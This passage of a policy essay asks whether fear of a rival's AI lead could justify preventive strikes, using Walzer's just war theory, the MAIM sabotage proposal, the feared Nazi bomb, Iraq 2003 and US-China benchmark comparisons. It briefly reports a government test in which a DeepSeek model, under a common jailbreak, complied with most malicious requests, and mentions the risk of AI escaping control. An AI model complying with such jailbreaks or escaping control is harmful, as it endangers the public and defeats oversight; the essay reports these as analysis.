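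American intelligence agencies describe a contest for leadership in AI. Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US* quotes their 2025 assessment that China almost certainly had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) repeated the date in its annual threat assessment and warned that rivals' progress in AI was challenging American competitiveness and "national security advantages". Losing an advantage is a real harm, but it is the same complaint Bacon made about a growing neighbour. The agencies do not claim that China intends to use AI to end American independence, though they have every reason to look for such an intention.

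Their assessment has limits. It deals mainly with threats over the following year, so it could miss a plan that depends on AI nobody has built yet. It also comes from an administration with its own priorities.

Taiwan is in a different position because Beijing openly says it will use force to achieve unification if necessary, and China's army is developing the plans and equipment to do so. But the agencies judged that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027, had no fixed timetable, and would prefer to unify with Taiwan without fighting. According to Fox News, the 2024 and 2025 assessments had not explicitly stated China's intent.

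The Washington Times (2026) said this played down large Chinese operations around Taiwan, and contrasted it with warnings from American commanders that China's military had orders to be ready for a strike on the island by 2027. The Pentagon's report of December 2025 said that China expected to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Both views could be right, because leaders can order an army to be ready without having decided to attack.

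If China began massing an invasion force, Walzer's test might well permit Taiwan to strike first, but the targets would be ships, missiles and troops. A conflict over Taiwan is not a reason to attack an AI laboratory unless the laboratory's work is part of the invasion.

### Military AI and agreed limits

China is preparing to use AI in war. It wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". According to Dawn, American intelligence thought in 2025 that the Chinese military probably planned to use language models to produce fake news, imitate people and support attack networks.

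Walzer does not count ordinary arms racing as a threat "unless it violates some formally or tacitly agreed-upon limit". Military AI has very few such limits. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If either country secretly handed that decision to a machine, it would break a limit both had accepted. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit, especially a weaker power that was falling behind. There is no public evidence that China has broken the limit it accepted in 2024.

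Chinese hacking is the best evidence of active preparation against the United States. The U.S. Intelligence Community calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American government, business and infrastructure networks, and warns that it is placing capabilities in advance for use in attacks. Placing them goes beyond building up forces at home.

Walzer still warns against quickly reading hostile acts short of war as a sign that war is coming, since a state may commit them to keep a quarrel within limits. The scale of the expected harm also matters. The agencies expect that if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, Chinese cyberattacks would cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to American transport. That would be serious, but the country would still govern itself. The obvious response, finding and removing the intruders, does not require a first strike.

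Much more capable AI could make such attacks far worse than an assessment of today's hackers suggests, and a government might have little warning. But to justify striking first, the government would have to show that China was preparing such an attack, and a more capable Chinese model would not be enough evidence of that.

### The cost of waiting

In 1967 Israel could not keep its reservists mobilised, so waiting put it at a disadvantage. In late 2026 the United States still has ways to slow China down without fighting, so it is not clear that waiting hurts it.

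Advanced chips are the most important. Chinese companies had been getting around American export controls by renting computing power in other countries. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence for advanced chips wherever the subsidiaries are located (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). The guidance did not stop Chinese companies from using chips that somebody else owned. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a further rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

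The effects may be large. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing. This estimate comes from unnamed sources at a time when Chinese companies have reason to complain about the rule.

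American companies are also trying to stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to the flagship model of another Chinese laboratory, Z.AI, to the combination of chip restrictions and efforts to stop distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes similar pressure on the whole industry.

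However, the controls have gaps. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that distillation could undercut them, because a company that can copy an American model's abilities needs fewer chips to reach the same level. The controls also give Beijing more reason to make its own chips, which it is already trying to do. In ten years, the controls may have made China harder to slow down.

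Still, Walzer prefers measures short of war whenever they offer "similar or nearly similar effectiveness". A first strike would also be imperfect, since China could rebuild. A government that can still double the time between a rival's models by changing its licensing rules is not in the position Israel faced in 1967.

Washington has not acted as if waiting were dangerous either. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on sales to China of some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse such sales. They would now consider eligible sales case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. The government may have misjudged the danger, but it would be strange for it to let China buy powerful chips and then, later the same year, claim a right to bomb the buildings that house them.

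Delay may look worse from Beijing, because American companies lead and the new rule might widen the gap. The U.S. Intelligence Community reports that Chinese leaders have long believed that Washington wants to contain China's rise and undermine the Party's rule. A Chinese official could therefore argue that his country's chances are shrinking every month, as Israel's were in 1967.

Walzer's test would not permit China to strike first on those grounds. Refusing to sell China chips is not a threat of war. President Trump's talk of winning the AI race is not one either, because Walzer discounts the "boastful ranting" of political leaders. The same standard has to apply to Chinese talk of leading the world in AI by 2030.

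### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) puts much less weight on intent. In it, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the AI data company Scale AI) predict that states will sabotage any rival that makes a bid for AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could destroy it in return.

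"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a rival's bid for superintelligence endangers other states whether or not the rival keeps control of its AI. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain a "strategic monopoly", meaning enough power to overcome even nuclear deterrence. The paper concludes that a rival with far stronger AI than one's own would be a "severe national security emergency".

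So Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to spy on such a project and, if necessary, disrupt it. The responses escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres, though they think the last will probably be unnecessary. Large data centres are hard to defend, and building them deep underground would add years and enormous cost. Every government knows this, so Hendrycks and colleagues hope that none will try for a monopoly and that sabotage will remain mostly a threat.

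The proposal has attractions. It does not assume that the United States is the innocent party. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, partly because they expect China to see it as a threat and respond. They also want governments to reach an understanding in advance about what would provoke an attack, build large data centres away from cities, and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from everyday AI services.

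But the emergency they describe depends on how powerful the rival's AI is. They write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes that its project poses "an unacceptable risk". That is Bacon's standard, under which fear is enough to justify striking first. Their nuclear precedents are preventive too. Bertrand Russell proposed attacking the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program but decided against it. China tested a bomb in 1964 and has never used one in war. This is only one case, and deterrence could have failed, but it is hard to wish that the United States had attacked.

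Hendrycks and colleagues mostly predict what states will do, and they may be right that frightened governments will behave this way. The allies of 1701 were frightened too, and Walzer does not think their fear justified the war.

AI could still pose a sufficient threat. Suppose that a government announced that it would use superintelligence to disarm its rivals, built its best AI into its military plans for doing so, refused all inspection, and was a few weeks from success. It would have shown its intent and made active preparations, and waiting might be fatal. Walzer could hardly tell its rivals to wait until they were attacked. A first strike on that project would be much closer to 1967 than to 1701, but the evidence about China in 2026 shows nothing like such a project.

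A reckless project that means no harm is a harder case for Walzer. A laboratory might be about to lose control of a dangerous AI that its owners want to use for medicine. Walzer writes that, natural disasters aside, "I can only be threatened by someone who is threatening me", so his test would not justify striking this project first. Yet police may stop a man who is experimenting with explosives in a block of flats, even if he wishes his neighbours well. Walzer's test therefore seems too narrow, but its failure to cover recklessness does not help to show that a hostile state's lead is an emergency. If the leading projects are the most dangerous, the risk of recklessness also gives China more reason to worry about American laboratories than the United States has to worry about Chinese ones.

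Deterrence by sabotage may also be impractical. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what it would need, including clear red lines that each side can monitor and a credible ability and will to act. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let foreign governments see in and interfere. This last requirement conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan, since he wants American laboratories to lock everything down.

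Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they think that if a government could see an intelligence explosion under way in the rival country, it might take that risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. That would probably be the most dangerous moment, because the evidence would be alarming but ambiguous.

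### Force short of war

Sabotage may not need to pass the test for starting a war. In his 2006 preface to the book's fourth edition, Walzer argues that his case against preventive war does not apply to force short of war, and he calls for a separate, more permissive theory of when states may use it.

His example is Iraq between 1991 and 2003. Other countries enforced an embargo, the United Nations sent weapons inspectors, and American and allied aircraft kept Iraqi planes out of the north and south of the country. Stopping ships and bombing radar are legally acts of war, but Walzer thinks it is common sense that they are very different from an invasion, because they do not have war's "unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences". He writes that the system worked because it prevented both mass murder and the development of new weapons.

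Walzer accepts such force only in response to a threat of aggression or massacre from a brutal government that has done such things before and may do them again. It must also shield civilians as far as possible. He thinks it works best when many countries take part, though he accepts that one country may sometimes have to act alone.

Chip controls hardly need to pass Walzer's test for striking first, because a government that refuses to let its companies sell something is not using force. Even a wider embargo would count as force only if someone stopped ships to enforce it. Hacking a Chinese laboratory to ruin its work would be force. It might pass the test if the laboratory were preparing weapons for an attack on Taiwan, but preventing China from taking the lead in AI is not among Walzer's reasons for striking first.

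The permission to use limited force also weakens as the force escalates. Walzer allows limited force because it avoids the consequences of war. Iraq after 1991 was a defeated country without nuclear weapons, whereas China could retaliate against American data centres, satellites or ships, and each side might misjudge the other's next move. The kind of air strike that counted as limited force in southern Iraq would probably start a war if it hit a target near Beijing.

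Even the quieter methods depend on a hopeful guess about how China would react. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that some cyberattacks could disrupt a project with "minimal diplomatic fallout". They may be right, but Walzer, discussing the invasion of Iraq, says leaders are not morally allowed to be optimistic about the consequences when other people will bear the risk. A saboteur who misjudged Beijing's reaction would put lives at risk in Taiwan, Japan and the United States as well as China.

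Iraq also shows how a government can abandon containment while it is working. Walzer puts most of the blame on the Bush administration, which wanted a new regime from the start. But he also blames the countries that praised containment and left the Americans to do nearly all the work, because a state that has to enforce containment alone will be tempted by something quicker. Governments could abandon controls on AI chips for similar reasons. The controls work slowly, some chips get past them, and they need the cooperation of countries that would rather sell to both sides. Each time China releases a new model, someone will be able to argue that the controls have failed, even if China would have had a better model without them.

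## The feared German atomic bomb and how much evidence an emergency needs

People who want a crash program for AI often cite the Manhattan Project for its scale and speed. Like them, the scientists who first called for an American atomic bomb feared that a rival, Nazi Germany, would get there first. Germany never made a serious attempt, and the Americans did not learn this until late 1944. Haydn Belfield concludes from this in *Are you really in a race?* that anyone who believes there is a race to AGI should first make sure there is one.

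### What the scientists knew

In December 1938 a German team led by the chemist Otto Hahn discovered that a uranium atom can split when a neutron strikes it. The split releases energy. If it also releases enough new neutrons, they split more atoms in a chain reaction, and a fast enough chain reaction would make a bomb possible. In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had worked in Berlin and lived in New York, drafted a letter to warn President Roosevelt and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign it.

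In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939), Einstein called extremely powerful bombs "conceivable" but far from certain. His evidence about Germany was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American experiments. This evidence was thin, but Einstein asked only for someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists, help in finding uranium ore, and some money for laboratories. The government's first grant was $6,000 (Houghton, 2013, *The Principal Uncertainty*).

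By the summer of 1942 many of the scientists were close to panic. Their estimates of Germany's lead ranged from six months to three years. Houghton calls this fear reasonable, because Germany seemed to have everything a bomb required. Werner Heisenberg, one of the greatest physicists alive, had turned down several American jobs in 1939 to go home. Germany also had uranium from the Czechoslovak mines and probably from Belgium, and it had captured Europe's only working heavy water plant, at Rjukan in Norway. (Heavy water slows neutrons, which helps keep a chain reaction going.) The physicist Peter Debye, who had run the institute in Berlin, reported that nearly every German who knew anything about atomic physics had been going in and out of it. In June 1942 Szilard passed on a false report that Germany already had a chain reaction, which he had heard from a friend who had heard it from the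 son of a German physicist.

Nearly all of this evidence showed only that Germany was able to try for a bomb, not that it was trying. Lacking better evidence, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, assumed that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of their government and industry. The Nuclear Museum quotes him as saying that any other assumption "would have been unsound and dangerous."

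### What Germany was doing

In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the German authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results soon enough to help in the war. The army decided to hand its uranium project to a civilian research council. By June 1942 the scientists had concluded that separating the rare form of uranium needed for a bomb was too difficult in wartime, and they turned to reactors that might power ships. The government put its money into rockets instead. In August 1942 the United States Army set up the Manhattan Project.

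Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, cite an estimate that Germany spent 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war, compared with 2 billion on the V-2 rocket. They argue that the German bomb program "was never started", and so did not fail. No German physicist worked out how a bomb would function. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, had apparently done this within a few days in early 1940. The historian Mark Walker is kinder to the German scientists and thinks they did what they could with the materials they had. But he agrees that the Nazi state never made the enormous industrial effort a bomb required.

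The refugees' fear had some basis, however. Popp and colleagues rule out a German uranium bomb, but they think Germany might have been able to build a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined program by about the middle of 1940. Other German officials might have attempted such a program.

The Allies might also have found out sooner. *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* recounts a claim that Paul Rosbaud, a British spy, reported the German decision in 1942, though few documents support it. German physics journals were a better source. They published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by people a bomb project could hardly have done without. Peierls went through the journals for the first few years of the war, found no sign of a crash program, and later wrote that "on the whole, my findings were reassuring." Soviet scientists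 concluded from a book Heisenberg published on cosmic rays that Germany was not working on a bomb. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the American bomb, examined a German paper suggesting that Germany was far behind, but he warned that it might be a trick.

Popp and colleagues accept that no prudent intelligence officer would have treated all this as proof. But they think the Americans probably never studied the German journals systematically. A few physicists with access to a good library could have done so for a tiny fraction of the $2 billion the United States spent on the bomb.

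### Strasbourg

On 25 November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos entered Strasbourg, where German physicists had worked at the university. It found letters in which they gossiped about their research. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded that the Germans were about as far along as the Americans had been in 1940. They had no working reactor and had separated no significant amount of the uranium a bomb needs.

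By then people had already died because of the mistake. In November 1943 American aircraft bombed the heavy water plant at Rjukan and killed about 20 Norwegian civilians. The following February saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water towards Germany, and 14 Norwegians died. More deaths might have followed. After Strasbourg, General Eisenhower's chief of staff asked Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, whether the army should attack sooner and accept heavier casualties, before Germany could use a bomb. Bush told him that Eisenhower could take another couple of years if necessary. On 18 December an American agent named Moe Berg attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to kill Heisenberg if he became convinced that Germany was close to a bomb. He was not convinced and did not shoot.

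Walzer writes in *Just and Unjust Wars* that the discovery of November 1944 ended the scientists' "own supreme emergency" but not the program they had helped to launch. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos because his reason for being there had gone, but very few others did. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, describes the project's purpose changing gradually from deterring Germany to striking first at Japan. Walzer objects that Japan had never threatened peace and freedom as the Nazis had. The scientists had good reason to fear Hitler, but they had no control over what their government did with the bomb once that fear had passed.

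### Whether the scientists were justified

Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would not succeed, "I would never have lifted a finger." But he could not have known that in 1939. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished between what is right given the facts, given a person's beliefs, and given the evidence that person has. There was in fact no German bomb to race against, but Einstein was right to sign the letter given the evidence he had. A violent dictatorship was about to start a war, its scientists had discovered how to split uranium, and he was asking only for watchfulness and modest funds. He seems to have seen the decision both ways, since he told the chemist Linus Pauling in 1954 that signing the letter was a great mistake, but one with some justification.

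Walzer wants leaders to study the case closely as well as believe sincerely in the danger. The scientists and officials of 1942 did fairly well by that standard, since they had few ways to see inside Germany, a closed country at war. They did less well by early 1944, when the journals gave them reason to doubt the German lead and they did not investigate thoroughly.

How much evidence people need also depends on what they mean to do. Groves's assumption was a sensible basis for deciding how fast to work, because being wrong would mainly waste money. It would have been a terrible basis for shooting Heisenberg, since Berg could then have killed him merely because nobody could prove he was harmless. Berg's orders were better because they required him to be convinced of the danger first. The ferry sinking is harder to judge. The saboteurs knew that passengers would be on board, and London told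 them to go ahead. On the evidence in February 1944 they were probably justified, since Germany was at war with much of the world and heavy water had a known military use, even though the sinking did not avert any threat to the Norwegians who drowned.

Fear of a Chinese lead in AI rests on more guesswork than fear of a German atomic bomb did. In 1942 nobody needed to guess whether Hitler would use a bomb if he had one, and the Americans were mistaken only about whether he was close to getting it. With China, we have to estimate both how close it is to a lead and what its government would do with one.

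### Iraq in 2003

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 largely because its intelligence agencies believed that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear program. Investigators later found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991. In 2005 President Bush's commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their judgments about these weapons.

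According to the commission, this happened because Iraq had hidden weapons before and analysts assumed it was doing so again. They accepted evidence that fitted this view too readily and explained away evidence that did not. In effect, they wanted proof that Iraq had no weapons before they would change their minds. The CIA thought some aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium, although experts at the Department of Energy thought they were better suited to ordinary rockets, which turned out to be their purpose. Much of the case on biological weapons came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made his story up.

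Groves made almost the same assumption, but he used it to decide how hard to work, while the Bush administration used it to start a war. The administration also had a better alternative than Groves did, because United Nations inspectors were inside Iraq. On 7 March their nuclear chief, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no sign of a revived nuclear program. The invasion began 13 days later. A few more months of inspections would probably have shown that there was no nuclear threat.

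Governments also underestimate their rivals. American intelligence did not expect a Soviet atomic bomb before 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Houghton traces part of this error to a belief that Soviet science was backward, just as admiration for German science had made the German threat look bigger than it was. In both cases, Americans relied on their general opinion of a country's scientists instead of evidence about what those scientists were doing. The same habit could easily lead them to overestimate or underestimate China's progress in AI.

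The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) also cites the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. It recommends vigorous intelligence-gathering and a sober reading of the results, but does not conclude that every such race is a mistake. The history of the German bomb is consistent with this advice.

### How sure a government has to be

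Walzer thinks it "makes no sense" to quantify Britain's chances in 1940, and he doubts that different figures would change the moral argument unless they were very different. But he says that the more certain a German victory looked without the bombing, the more justifiable the bombing was. Applied to AI, this would require a government to show how likely disaster is without the forbidden measure. It would also have to accept that a weak case gives it only a weak justification, though a frightened government can always decide that it is certain enough.

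American law has a firmer standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, which is stricter than the usual civil test (more likely than not) but looser than the criminal one (beyond reasonable doubt). In *Addington v. Texas* (1979) the Supreme Court required it before a state may confine someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. Whether to confine someone often depends on a prediction of danger. Some international lawyers, including Mary Ellen O'Connell, think a state claiming self-defence should have to meet the same standard.

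For AI, clear and convincing evidence would mean showing that the danger as a whole is highly probable. A government would need something like test results for the rival's system, and orders or plans for using it against other countries. A forecast of when AGI will arrive would not be nearly enough. One could object that this standard is too strict when the harm is enormous, because a country might be conquered while its evidence was still only fairly good. In 1942 nobody had clear and convincing evidence of a German bomb program. But the standard would have ruled out killing Heisenberg on a rumour without stopping the Manhattan Project's research, since a country does not need that kind of proof to do physics.

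In *Striking First* (2008) the political scientist Michael Doyle proposes four tests for using force before an attack, and only one of them, likelihood, is about probability. The others are lethality (how many people would die if nobody acted), legitimacy (whether the response is proportionate, necessary and properly deliberated) and legality (whether the threat comes from lawful or unlawful conduct, and how lawful the response is). The legality test is a problem for anyone who wants to attack a Chinese laboratory, because no treaty forbids China to train a powerful model, whereas Iraq had spent years defying United Nations resolutions. The lethality test is also a problem, because a state with overwhelming AI might subjugate others without killing many people. A supporter of the attack would have to argue that lost freedom should count alongside lost lives, which is plausible and is also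 Walzer's view.

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane are more concerned with who checks the evidence. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they propose that a state wanting to act early must first put its case to an international body and agree to an impartial review afterwards. The state would face penalties if the review found that it had misrepresented the danger. A government that expected such penalties would probably be more careful with evidence like the defectors' claims and aluminium tubes cited in the case against Iraq.

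After a strike on an AI project, investigators could check whether the laboratory had the system the attacker described and whether the army had plans to use it, but not whether the rival would have gone on to dominate anyone, since the strike would have prevented that. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to submit to such a court, and a state could avoid it entirely by using secret sabotage. Still, a government could adopt part of the idea by itself by writing down beforehand what it believes about the rival's AI, giving the record to people outside its control, and publishing their findings later.

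The requirement of last resort gives some protection under any of these standards. Sandin discusses Brian Orend's reason for it, that the people in charge may be wrong about whether there is an emergency. They are more likely to be wrong in a crisis, when they are afraid and short of time. If they try milder measures first, they may discover the mistake before they kill anyone.

### The four links in numbers

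The table gives illustrative figures that a cautious person and an alarmed person might assign to the four links in the claim about a rival's AI lead. Each figure is conditional on the links above it holding.

| Link | Cautious | Alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI arrives soon | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The rival gets it first | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Its lead becomes overwhelming power | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| It uses that power to destroy or subjugate others | 0.3 | 0.6 |
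| All four | about 0.5% | about 13% |

The two people's estimates never differ by more than a factor of three on any one link, but the alarmed person's total is about 23 times the cautious person's. Walzer thought very different figures like these might matter.

The recent acceleration in AI makes 0.2 look too low for the first link. But even if both people became certain that advanced AI was coming soon, their totals would rise only to about 3% and 21%. Faster progress cannot raise either total further, because the remaining doubt is about who gets the AI, what it can do and how its owner uses it.

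Calculations like this can mislead. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the first stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances at the later ones should go up. Similarly, a China that had overtaken American companies would probably be better at turning AI into power than China is now, and the third figure has to allow for that. Some routes to disaster may also skip a step, such as a rival dominating its neighbours with AI well short of AGI. For these reasons, the cautious total could be several times too low.

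Suppose that a raid on a Chinese data centre would certainly kill 100 people and halve the chance that China gets advanced AI first. The raid would reduce the danger by about a quarter of a percentage point on the cautious person's estimate, and by about six points on the alarmed person's. Suppose also that the raid had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war about as bad as subjugation. The cautious person should then think the raid makes disaster more likely, even before counting the 100 deaths, while the alarmed person would still find it makes disaster less likely.

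The alarming figures might support the wager if only arithmetic mattered, but Walzer would first ask whether other means were available. If chip controls could also halve the chance of China reaching advanced AI first, the raid would reduce the danger by only about three more percentage points. If better security and a working agreement reduced the danger further, the raid would achieve even less but kill the same number of people. Even on the alarming figures, most of the argument for the raid depends on there being no alternative.

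A defender of the raid can rightly reply that small chances of vast harm still count. A 0.5% chance that a country will lose its freedom is a good reason to spend money on security, intelligence and defence. But the raid would kill the 100 people in the data centre for the sake of someone else's safety. Sandin makes a similar point about epidemics, where he thinks it would be morally unacceptable to expose other people to great risks to reduce one's own very slightly.

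If a half-percent chance of catastrophe were enough to justify killing, China could use the same calculation against the United States, and would have to give the second link a higher probability because American companies are ahead. China could also use the argument, which some people accept, that the stakes are so large or so permanent that even a tiny probability outweighs everything else.

Even a small chance that the forbidden measure will itself cause a disaster counts against using it. Before the first atomic test, the Manhattan Project's scientists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations ruled it out. Sandin asks what would have happened if they had been wrong. People who race to build superintelligence because of a small chance that China will dominate the world have to apply the same reasoning to the chance that their own AI will escape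 control. That chance is harder to calculate than the one the physicists faced, and nobody has ruled it out.

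## DeepSeek and the measured gap between American and Chinese AI

In 1942, Americans had to guess what German physicists were building. Chinese AI is easier to check, because Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released a downloadable model called R1. Within a week it had caused a panic on Wall Street and in Washington.

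### What R1 did and what it cost

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had previewed its own reasoning model, o1, four months earlier. DeepSeek reported that R1 did about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also explained its method and charged a small fraction of OpenAI's price.

The figure that caused the most alarm was $5.6 million. DeepSeek had given it a month earlier as the cost of training V3, the model from which it made R1. DeepSeek based the figure on 2.788 million hours of use of Nvidia's H800 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It stated in its paper that this covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent more than $1 billion on servers. People who compared the $5.6 million with the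 billions that American companies were spending on data centres were therefore comparing the cost of one training run with the cost of a company's whole stock of equipment.

DeepSeek did train R1 efficiently, however. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the training took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released the month after R1, took nearly 90 times as many and scored about the same on Epoch's combined index of AI capability. The comparison somewhat favors R1, because the version of Grok 3 in the index did not reason at length before answering.

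On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in American stock market history. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) puts the total loss in American technology stocks at $1 trillion. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", President Trump called it a "wake-up call", and Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI.

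Investors and politicians feared different things. Investors worried that AI would need fewer chips, which would hurt Nvidia whichever country was ahead, so the crash was never good evidence of a danger to the United States. Investors soon changed their minds, and in July 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

### What the government's testers found

In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests comparing three DeepSeek models, including R1, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, and solved over 20% more of the tasks in software engineering and hacking. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average to use. When testers used a common trick for getting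 around safety training, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." This was a fair conclusion in September, but it does not show that people were wrong to be impressed by R1 in January. GPT-5, the strongest American model in the tests, came out more than six months after R1.

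CAISI's later reports make it less likely that it marks Chinese models down, even though its job includes advancing American leadership in AI. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, CAISI (2026) judged that the Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. CAISI had also reversed its earlier finding on cost, since DeepSeek's next flagship, V4 Pro, was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

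### Sputnik and the missile gap

Andreessen's comparison with Sputnik is apt, though probably not in the way he intended. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The achievement was real, and Americans concluded from it that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of such missiles. In August 1958, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets could have 100 in service in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962.

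Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". Then the first American spy satellites photographed the Soviet Union, and in September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, while the United States had dozens.

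The mistake was to treat the ability to build one missile as evidence of a large force. People made a similar mistake in 2025, when they treated one excellent model as evidence that China was taking the lead. In some ways AI is harder to assess than missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that it can't easily be counted, as planes and missiles can, and that measurements of its capabilities are often far off. Satellite photographs of launch pads helped Americans assess Soviet missiles, but they can't show how capable a model is. However, Americans could download DeepSeek's model and examine it directly, which they couldn't do with Soviet missiles.

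### The gap in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the strongest public models are American and the best Chinese ones trail them by some months, so a Chinese lead is still a forecast.

In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) describes the latest ranking from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is first with 65 points, and models from OpenAI and Google have 62. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is 12th with 47.

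Two months earlier, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Stanford's AI Index had put it at 2.7% in the spring, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). A score of 47 is 28% below 65, but China did not fall that far behind in two months. Artificial Analysis had made its test harder in late October by adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished problems. On the old version, the same Kimi model ranked fourth.

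CAISI's method of scoring models helps to explain how both figures can be honest. It borrows from the theory of school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

In its report on V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) rates ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by about ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any task should be about 14 times V4 Pro's. The table applies this ratio to three imaginary tasks.

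| Task | V4 Pro succeeds | GPT-5.5 succeeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 99.6% | about 5 points |
| Medium | 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| Hard | 5% | 42% | 37 points |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but a test made up mostly of easy tasks would show near parity. CAISI's real results follow this pattern. V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on three sets of school competition mathematics, where both were close to full marks. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The harder tests matter more to a claim of emergency, because a rival's results in school mathematics give little reason to fear it.

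### Months behind

A lag in months is easier to interpret than a percentage, but it also depends on the test. The clearest example is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the next day that America's "commanding lead" was gone, though it added that newer American models might restore some of it. Moonshot had published results on 35 benchmarks, none of which tested hacking, and K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them.

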